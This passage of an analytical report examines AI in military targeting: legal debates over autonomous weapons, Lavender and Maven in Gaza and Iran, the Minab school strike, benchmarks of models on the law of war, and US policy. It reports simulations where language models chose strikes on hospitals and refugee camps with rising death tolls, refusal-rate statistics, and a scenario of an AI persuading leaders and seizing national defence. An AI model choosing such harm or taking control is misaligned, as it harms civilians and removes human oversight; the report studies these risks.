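| Assessing reliability | Judging how far to trust that information | Partly the weapon, using a level of certainty that people set | Partly the weapon, using a level of certainty that people set |
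| Legal characterisation | Deciding that something is a lawful target | People, for a whole class of radars | People, for whole classes of vehicle |
| Individuation | Confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing the other steps were about | The weapon, by the hostile signal itself | The weapon, by learned visual features, while tracking the target |

Sari argues that the duty is not complete until someone or something has confirmed that the particular object belongs to the class people approved. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry. International judges have also insisted on examining specific targets. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, they did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside its walls.

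States disagree about how certain a target's identification must be before an attack. Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the earlier example, the recogniser's alarms were correct 99 percent of the time in the desert and 49 percent in the city, so it would pass Norway's test in the desert and narrowly fail it in the city. Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and on how much harm an error could do, so it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold.

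The ICRC takes the stricter view that machines can carry out technical tasks, but decisions about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The people using the weapon must therefore assess every possible strike before they activate it, including anything that might trigger the weapon anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC concedes that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, places and duration.

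Sari replies that nobody can verify an individual target before one exists. If people must make every legal assessment, and the last assessment can happen only after launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not believe this, so Sari thinks it must drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He finds nothing in the treaty that reserves verification for humans, although humans remain responsible for it. In his view, a system that holds fire when its confidence is too low would be properly applying the legal presumption in favour of civilians.

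The ICRC's partial answer is that if everything that could match the target profile in an area is certain to be a lawful target, the commander has in effect approved each strike in advance, and the weapon has only a technical task. This holds for a Harpy in an area where the only matching signals come from enemy air defences. Sari and the ICRC would allow much the same use there, though they would describe it differently.

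The ICRC and Sari disagree in practice when lawful and unlawful targets are mixed together. The ICRC would keep the weapon out of such places however good it was. Sari would allow it to operate there if it could verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. But he says that, other things being equal, the law requires people to take part where they could feasibly do the work with greater confidence. Machine intelligence therefore matters much more on Sari's reading. Even so, his test is whether the machine can do a particular task, and a weapon could pass that test for targeting vehicles long before it could pass it for targeting people.

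Sari also cautions that if a weapon that learns changed its own target profile or level of certainty after launch, it would become hard to say whether the weapon was applying a legal decision that people had made or making a new one.

### When ability is beside the point

Some critics would object even to a machine that judged perfectly. In October 2013, Human Rights Watch called on nations to agree that only a human should decide to use lethal force against another human. Amanda Sharkey, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, separates arguments about whether autonomous weapons can follow the law from arguments about whether anyone should use them even if they can. Only the first kind could support the claim that autonomous targeting requires AGI, because an objection to machines deciding to kill, however able they are, would apply to AGI too.

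Shany and Shereshevsky make an argument of the second kind. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may be more precise than humans and better at obeying the law, but object that such weapons would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. A human soldier can choose not to kill someone he is legally entitled to kill, and they think this freedom is essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. They also look for a legal basis for human control, and find some support in the general principles of the law of war and more in human rights law.

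In 2012, Human Rights Watch described a hypothetical case in which a child points a gun at a robot and the robot shoots. The shooting might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or go another way.

Engineers could program a robot never to shoot children, and it might follow that rule more reliably than a terrified soldier would. The rule would save this child, but it would be one more order for the machine to follow, and it would cover only the cases someone had thought of. A machine that could decide for itself when to show mercy would come closer to what Shany and Shereshevsky value, though the choice would still not be a human one. Armies might also hesitate to buy a weapon that could refuse a lawful order.

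Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to whether a soldier complies with the law, that its benefits are far smaller than the harm caused by stress and anger, and that it can itself lead to bad outcomes. The first point is not a reply to Shany and Shereshevsky, who already grant that the machine complies. The second is, at least for anyone who cares mainly about how many people die. If machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, refusing to use them in order to preserve the possibility of mercy would mean accepting twice as many civilian deaths.

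Heller quotes a moral objection from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller answers that an autonomous weapon does not decide to kill anyone, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. In his view, the people who chose what it would attack made the decision, and critics who say otherwise are treating a machine as if it were a person.

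This answer fits the Harpy well, but it fits less well as machines become more capable. Suppose a weapon could watch the man beside the road, work out from the weather, the ditch and the history of the village that he was laying a mine, and kill him for reasons nobody had written down. Heller would still call it an instrument of the people who built and launched it, even if they could not have foreseen what it would do. But they would have chosen the man's death only in a very general sense. General intelligence might make the weapon much better at following the law but also give Heyns a stronger reason to object to it.

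## Can today's general-purpose models make the harder targeting judgements?

A general-purpose model could, for example, connect a picture of the man with the shovel to a patrol's report of a flooded drain, which a recogniser aboard a drone cannot do. In a test on written scenarios in early 2026, the best general-purpose model made lawful recommendations about nine times in ten, but models small enough to run on a laptop did so fewer than four times in ten. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison with human officers making the same judgements.

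### What a language model could do

A language model works with text, and a vision-language model works with pictures as well. Either could help with several parts of the targeting process:

1. **Combining reports.** The model reads patrol reports, intercepted messages and descriptions of satellite images, and works out which of them concern the same place or person.
2. **Proposing targets.** An officer asks for every missile battery within range of a port, and the model returns a ranked list.
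3. **Checking proposals against rules.** The model compares each target with the No-Strike List, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and points out possible conflicts.
4. **Explaining a recommendation.** The model gives its reasons and cites the reports behind them.

A mistake in one of these tasks can carry over into the next. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that looks for an enemy commander's collaborators by tracing contacts, photographs and places visited. It might flag someone who merely went to the same school as the commander, or invent a connection. An explanation would help an officer catch the mistake if it cited a report she could read. But a model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

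An onboard recogniser only labels what its camera sees, so its mistakes are mostly about what things look like. A large language model usually runs in a data centre, takes longer to answer, and can misinterpret the facts. A drone could consult one by radio, but the jamming that makes onboard autonomy attractive would cut that link too.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has for years used Gospel, Lavender and other AI systems to combine intelligence and recommend targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Gospel, also known as Habsora, mostly recommends buildings, and Lavender recommends people.

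Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. They said the system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. Humans approved the attacks, but one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

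If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list and some attacks also killed people who were not on it.

As the officers described it, Lavender was a narrow system that looked for patterns in data about people. Working out who is a fighter is one of the hardest inferences in targeting, yet their account suggests that an army largely relied on a narrow system to do it. Lavender was still a decision-support system, since a person approved each attack, but 20 seconds is too short to do much more than accept its output.

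### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has used a general-purpose model in targeting. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven gained access to Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and choose the unit and munitions for each strike. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

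When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

Accounts of what Claude did differ widely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Washington Institute calls it a "reasoning layer" within Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. These differences matter because summarising a file on a building is a much smaller task than proposing the building as a target. According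 to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, the US government has acknowledged in a lawsuit that it also used Grok, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, recorded at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 123 children among the dead.

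American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the warning never reached the people who needed it, partly because their computer systems did not share information.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. In their account, the compound was on a list of fixed targets that the military had built over decades and its lawyers had scrutinised. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

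A Bloomberg investigation in October attributed a larger role to Maven. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg described a human decision process and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final call.

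These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a record, Maven seems to have passed the error on, and people approved the result. The main dispute is whether Maven made people less likely to notice the error. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It is not known whether Claude ever handled the file on the school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

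The campaign's speed is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people shared the work, and they could review fixed targets before the war began. Reviewers would be under more time pressure with targets that Maven proposed during the fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says that operators have very little time to check the intelligence behind a proposed target and that mistakes will follow.

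Minab is also poor evidence that general-purpose models cannot judge such a target, because nobody has shown that a model was asked whether the building was a school. A model with web search might have found the business listing, and a narrow program that compared satellite images might have flagged the new walls. Albergotti reports that reviewers could have requested such a comparison, but that it is unclear whether they did.

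Central Command appears to have reached a similar conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that it has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries don't get AI features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

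Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes another case, which has received less attention. An American strike in Iraq in 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent and Airwars investigated his death and identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, though this does not establish that the AI made the mistake.

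### Testing models on the law of war

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. They disguised the countries and places, and removed scenarios that the models seemed to have memorised. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations involving, for example, human shields, heritage sites or military equipment beside a hospital.

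The compliance score is the share of legal constraints a model followed. The tactical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers choice of target, use of forces, timing and protection of the model's own side.

| Model | Legal compliance | Tactical score, open ground | Tactical score, city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
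| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3 Mini (small) | 35.0% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 31.0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The larger models have some real ability to make these judgements. A machine could not decide what to do about a rocket launcher beside a clinic from a list of target types, but Claude usually recommended something lawful in such cases. It still broke about 8 constraints in every 100. That would be a terrible rate for a weapon, but one cannot apply it to ordinary targeting because the scenarios are deliberately difficult. Developers have also released stronger models since Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026.

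Models that identified more of the relevant constraints broke fewer of them. Li and colleagues infer that most violations came from failing to identify that a rule applied, not from breaking a rule the model had identified. The large commercial models tended to make subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Reasoning step by step before answering helped prevent violations. The models did much worse when the researchers deleted parts of the scenarios to imitate gaps in military intelligence.

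The small models matter most for drones, because a large one will not fit on board. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop with a graphics processor that draws about 150 watts. Decisions took 27 to 31 seconds on average, well over the researchers' limit of 5. Heavy compression cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds but damaged the models' judgement. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. In early 2026, then, the models that came closest to fitting on a small drone had very little judgement, and those with the best judgement were too big. Better chips and better small models could change this. A ship already has room for a much larger computer.

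The scores have two problems. First, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were the judges, so they marked their own answers as well as everyone else's. They used checklists written by experts in military law, which limits favouritism but does not remove it. Second, the models read descriptions by someone who had already looked at the battlefield and decided what to write down. If a scenario says "a man is burying an object beside the road", its writer has already made much of the judgement about the man with the shovel.

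How often a model refuses requests is a poor guide to its judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude 8.1 percent, but Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, yet no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

### Models as wartime leaders

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models do over a series of decisions. In each simulation, six copies of one model played the leaders of six invented countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every leader could choose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

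At least one leader attacked a civilian target in about two-thirds of the simulations with LLaMA-3.1, a third of those with GPT-4o and a sixth of those with Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (three per turn for each of six leaders over 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1's average was only about 1.4 percent of the maximum, but a rare choice becomes likely to happen at least once in a long enough war.

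The models also chose deadlier strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the death toll of each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asks one question at a time would miss this drift. Drinkall describes an earlier experiment by Mavi and colleagues (2025) that measured how often models refused plainly unlawful orders. A model could pass that test and still choose worse and worse targets without being ordered to.

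These results are hard to apply to real targeting because the menu included a refugee camp, which no NATO target list does. A model playing a national leader in a game may also behave differently from one checking a file for an officer, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The differences between them still matter because an army choosing a supplier is also choosing how much risk to civilians it will accept.

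Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals, and split legal reasoning into separate tasks. Overall accuracy ranged from 34 to 58 percent across models, and results on individual tasks ranged from 2.5 to 77 percent. The benchmark covers human rights law rather than the law of war, so these figures do not contradict the 92 percent in WARBENCH, but they suggest that a model can reach an acceptable recommendation more easily than it can set out the law behind it.

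### Comparisons with people

None of WARBENCH's five research questions compares a model with a human officer, and Drinkall's simulations had no human players. We therefore cannot tell whether 92 percent is better or worse than a tired officer would do with the same scenarios.

The US Air Force's DASH-2 exercise compared people with AI tools at planning how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but not all their plans would have worked.

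The AI tools produced much better plans in the next exercise, DASH 3. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those by human planners, who typically took 19 minutes. These figures compare the best machines with typical humans, and they come from the officer in charge of developing the technology. The exercise also tested planning around fuel, timing and routes, which software can calculate, whereas the hard legal cases depend on what people intend and what a place is for.

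Human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to Pentagon figures quoted by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, the same figures put Maven below 30 percent. They became public in 2024 and describe narrow image recognition, so they are weak evidence of what a vision-language model could do now.

A useful experiment would be to give the same intelligence files, with some crucial facts missing or false, to officers, to models, and to officers working with a model. The hardest part would be establishing the correct answers, because in real cases investigators may take years to learn who was in a building, or may never learn.

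### Anthropic's warning about reliability

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei published a statement on the use of Claude in weapons. He wrote that the most capable AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. But he thought they could not yet be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist.

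The Pentagon's answer was mostly about who gets to decide how Claude is used. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier set further limits. It also said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. Neither position contradicts Amodei's claim about reliability.

Amodei gave no error rates, so his statement is expert opinion rather than a test result. He knows the models well, and companies rarely say that their product is not good enough for a major customer. The refusal also hurt Anthropic, since Klare reports that the government barred it from military work as a result. But a company has reasons to avoid blame for what its product does in a war. The WARBENCH results, which came out the following month, fit his view, as does Albergotti's report in March that language models were still a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.

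Amodei's claim is about how often models fail, and it does not imply that they would need to become AGI first. Even a model that knew more than any officer could fail too often to be trusted with a weapon.

### Uneven ability and the idea of a threshold

In November 2026, AI models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. In the same month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. This was the best available score, but the model still fell short of that standard on almost six projects in ten. Progress had been rapid, since the best agent scored only 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues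 introduced the test in October 2025.

Part of the reason may be that a model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and keep the one a proof checker accepts. A freelance client judges the whole product, and one unusable file can ruin it. Targeting is more like freelance work in this respect, because no program can confirm that the man with the shovel is laying a mine.

A single AGI threshold does not describe today's general-purpose models well. They have passed it if AGI means beating the best humans at something difficult, but not if it means matching a competent person at everything. Under either definition, a commander still would not know whether a model can recognise a surrender. Even within WARBENCH, Claude's tactical score fell from 0.93 in wars between states to 0.75 in "hybrid" conflicts, where it is often unclear who is fighting.

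A model might therefore fall short of AGI because it edits videos badly, yet still be better than most officers at finding errors in a target file. Another might match humans on average in every field but make rare, bizarre mistakes about hospitals. For targeting, it is more useful to know how well a system does each task under different conditions, and how bad its worst errors are, than whether it counts as AGI.

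A reasonable reply in favour of a general threshold is that nobody can list the difficult cases of war in advance, so a system with no large gaps in its knowledge would be less likely to meet one it could not handle. This is a good reason to want broad ability in a weapon that operates among civilians, but not in one that attacks submarines.

### What superhuman intelligence might add

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published by the US Marine Corps University Press, argues that AGI will transform war within about a decade. By AGI, Zweibelson means a machine that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. He thinks armed forces could not contain or manage it with their existing ideas about strategy. In the article's opening scenario, set in 2030, an American system persuades the country's leaders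 that only it can stop its Chinese rival, and takes control of national defence. Within hours, the two systems have destroyed each other and nearly all advanced technology.

The scenario is a warning about handing over control, and Zweibelson's larger claim is that such machines would change what war is. That is different from claiming that a weapon needs superhuman intelligence to select targets. Still, there are at least three parts of targeting where it might help:

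- **Choosing target categories.** In Iran, the head of Central Command reportedly warned in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran went on fighting. Feldstein says that current systems generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether striking them will bring victory. A much better strategist might have found the few targets that mattered, or predicted that no amount of bombing would work.
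- **Planning campaigns.** Destroying one bridge changes which roads an enemy uses, which units run short of fuel and which towns go without food. A superhuman planner might follow many more of these effects than a human staff can. It would be hard to check its advice, since a war happens only once and nobody sees how the other plan would have gone.
- **Anticipating deception.** Such a machine might work out what an enemy wanted it to believe and notice that a row of tanks was too convenient. But an enemy with a similar machine could use it to design better decoys.

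Nobody appears to have shown that autonomous targeting needs superhuman intelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Human officers already choose target categories, plan campaigns and look for deception, often badly, so a machine that did these things equally well could take over those decisions. A task requires superhuman ability only when people can't do it, such as stopping a missile that is seconds from a ship. That task requires faster reactions than people have, which the automated Phalanx gun already provides.

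## What besides machine intelligence decides when humans are removed?

Some military targeting systems work with less human supervision than others that use more capable AI. American forces used Maven and Claude in the Iran war, but people still approved the strikes. Russia's V2U drone reportedly has only a simple object detector, but the late-2025 version had no modem, so nobody could veto its targets after launch. Earlier V2Us used the mobile network, which Ukraine could jam or shut off. Russia has not explained why it removed the modem, but the most likely reason is that its operators could no longer rely on the connection.

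An army's decision about when to let a machine act alone also depends on what the army loses by keeping a person involved and on who must agree to remove that person.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

Suppose a pilot is flying a drone towards a truck and jamming cuts the video 2 km from the truck. The drone's designers have to decide in advance whether it will then abandon the attack, continue to the truck if the pilot has already locked on, or look for a target by itself. Only the last option takes target selection away from the pilot. The high hit rates that CSIS reported from Ukraine are for drones that continue to a target a person chose, so much of the known benefit of autonomy is available without letting the drone choose its target.

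Letting a weapon choose its own target becomes more attractive if jamming starts before the operator has found one, or if the targets are beyond radio range. An army can also avoid jamming by guiding the weapon through a wire, which keeps the operator in charge but limits the weapon's range.

The speed of an attack can also affect whether humans are removed. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that first appears on radar 15 km from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds. That may be long enough for an officer to approve one shot. If ten missiles arrive together and each approval takes 8 seconds, the officer will have time to approve only six shots. Militaries call this a saturation attack, and it is the clearest case for letting a machine fire without human approval.

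Some time pressure is self-inflicted, though. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that an army that uses AI to shorten its own decision time cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right, since staff planning to bomb a building can usually take another hour, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile.

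The third pressure is a shortage of operators. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army cannot fly more drones at once than it has pilots on duty. In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap drones within two years. Ukraine built about 5,500 drones a day in 2024.

Software that handles the flying lets one person supervise several drones, even if it does not select targets. An operator could send ten drones against one formation of tanks, and they would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. Having one operator works less well when ten drones find ten different objects at once, because that person has to judge them all.

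### Testing, trust and procurement

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software meets its specification. Human Rights Watch notes that this is hard to do with AI, so testers rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. Ruling out rare errors takes many trials. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on 300 civilian vehicles, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 100, because a recogniser that bad would pass the test about 5 percent of the time. Testers would need to run it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, roughly what the recogniser in the earlier example needed in a city. The result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

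The Pentagon may also be short of testers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that government auditors found the department's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. Such shortages could delay the fielding of weapons if officials insist on full testing, or speed it up if they do not.

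Commanders who will be blamed for an autonomous weapon's mistakes have good reason to hold it back until they see evidence that it works. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Some officers also think the rules forbid more than they do. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that no operator directs after activation. But in 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The official who spoke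 to NOTUS similarly said that under the policy a human operator "has always been in the loop". A misreading like Pelini's can keep a weapon out of service as effectively as a real prohibition.

People can also trust a machine more than the evidence supports. A person can then remain formally in the loop while the machine makes the decision in practice. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

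Even a weapon that works and that commanders want can wait years for a contract. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance in November meant to shorten the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

### The approval procedure in Directive 3000.09

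American policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials at two points, on top of the usual steps for buying a weapon:

1. **Before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
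2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. By now the officials want results rather than plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Operators need training and clear controls for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must have completed a full review.
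3. **After a substantial change.** A modified weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The third rule could matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's, where engineers retrain recognisers whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. Adding a new class of target, such as buses, would probably require a new approval. Retraining a drone to recognise the same trucks under striped paint might not, even though the new paint is a countermeasure. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as familiar that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. A review that takes longer than the enemy needs to repaint its trucks would be a handicap.

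Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. The table applies the rules to examples as if the United States were proposing each one today.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone, able to look for another truck if the link fails | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Phalanx, with its crew supervising | No | It defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave little time |
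| A similar gun that fires at people | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as targets |
| Harpy | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not a supervised defence |
| Maven | Probably not | It does not itself apply force |

The first two drones might differ only in their software, so an update could turn a weapon that needs no senior approval into one that needs senior approval twice. Because the procedure covers weapons, it probably wouldn't apply to a program that proposes a thousand targets a day for people to approve.

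The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from an operator. A drone in that situation without a link cannot get that input, so it must break off. Within those limits, an approved weapon may keep selecting targets with nobody watching.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, but gives no figure for "acceptable". In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews at the request of any one of the four senior officials. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

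It is hard to tell how much the procedure has slowed anything. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. DefenseScoop reported in October 2023 that the Pentagon was still saying little about its reviews. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

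### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered another revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the updated directive and requires a review of it every year after that. There seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one.

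The memorandum leaves the content of the update fairly open. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust and controllable. An official could cite the instruction on barriers to drop one of the two senior reviews, or the instruction on reliability and control to keep both.

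The memorandum is clearer on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz, in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that accountability for AI rests with the military chain of command rather than external regulators. The supplier rules weaken companies' ability to limit how the military uses their models. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, can still say so, but it may lose its contracts if it tries to enforce that view.

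### Bills in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it could not rewrite a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the existing review process into law. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would also require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
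- records of the data and logic behind each target selection
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further than the committee's text on nuclear weapons by banning AI from targeting them.

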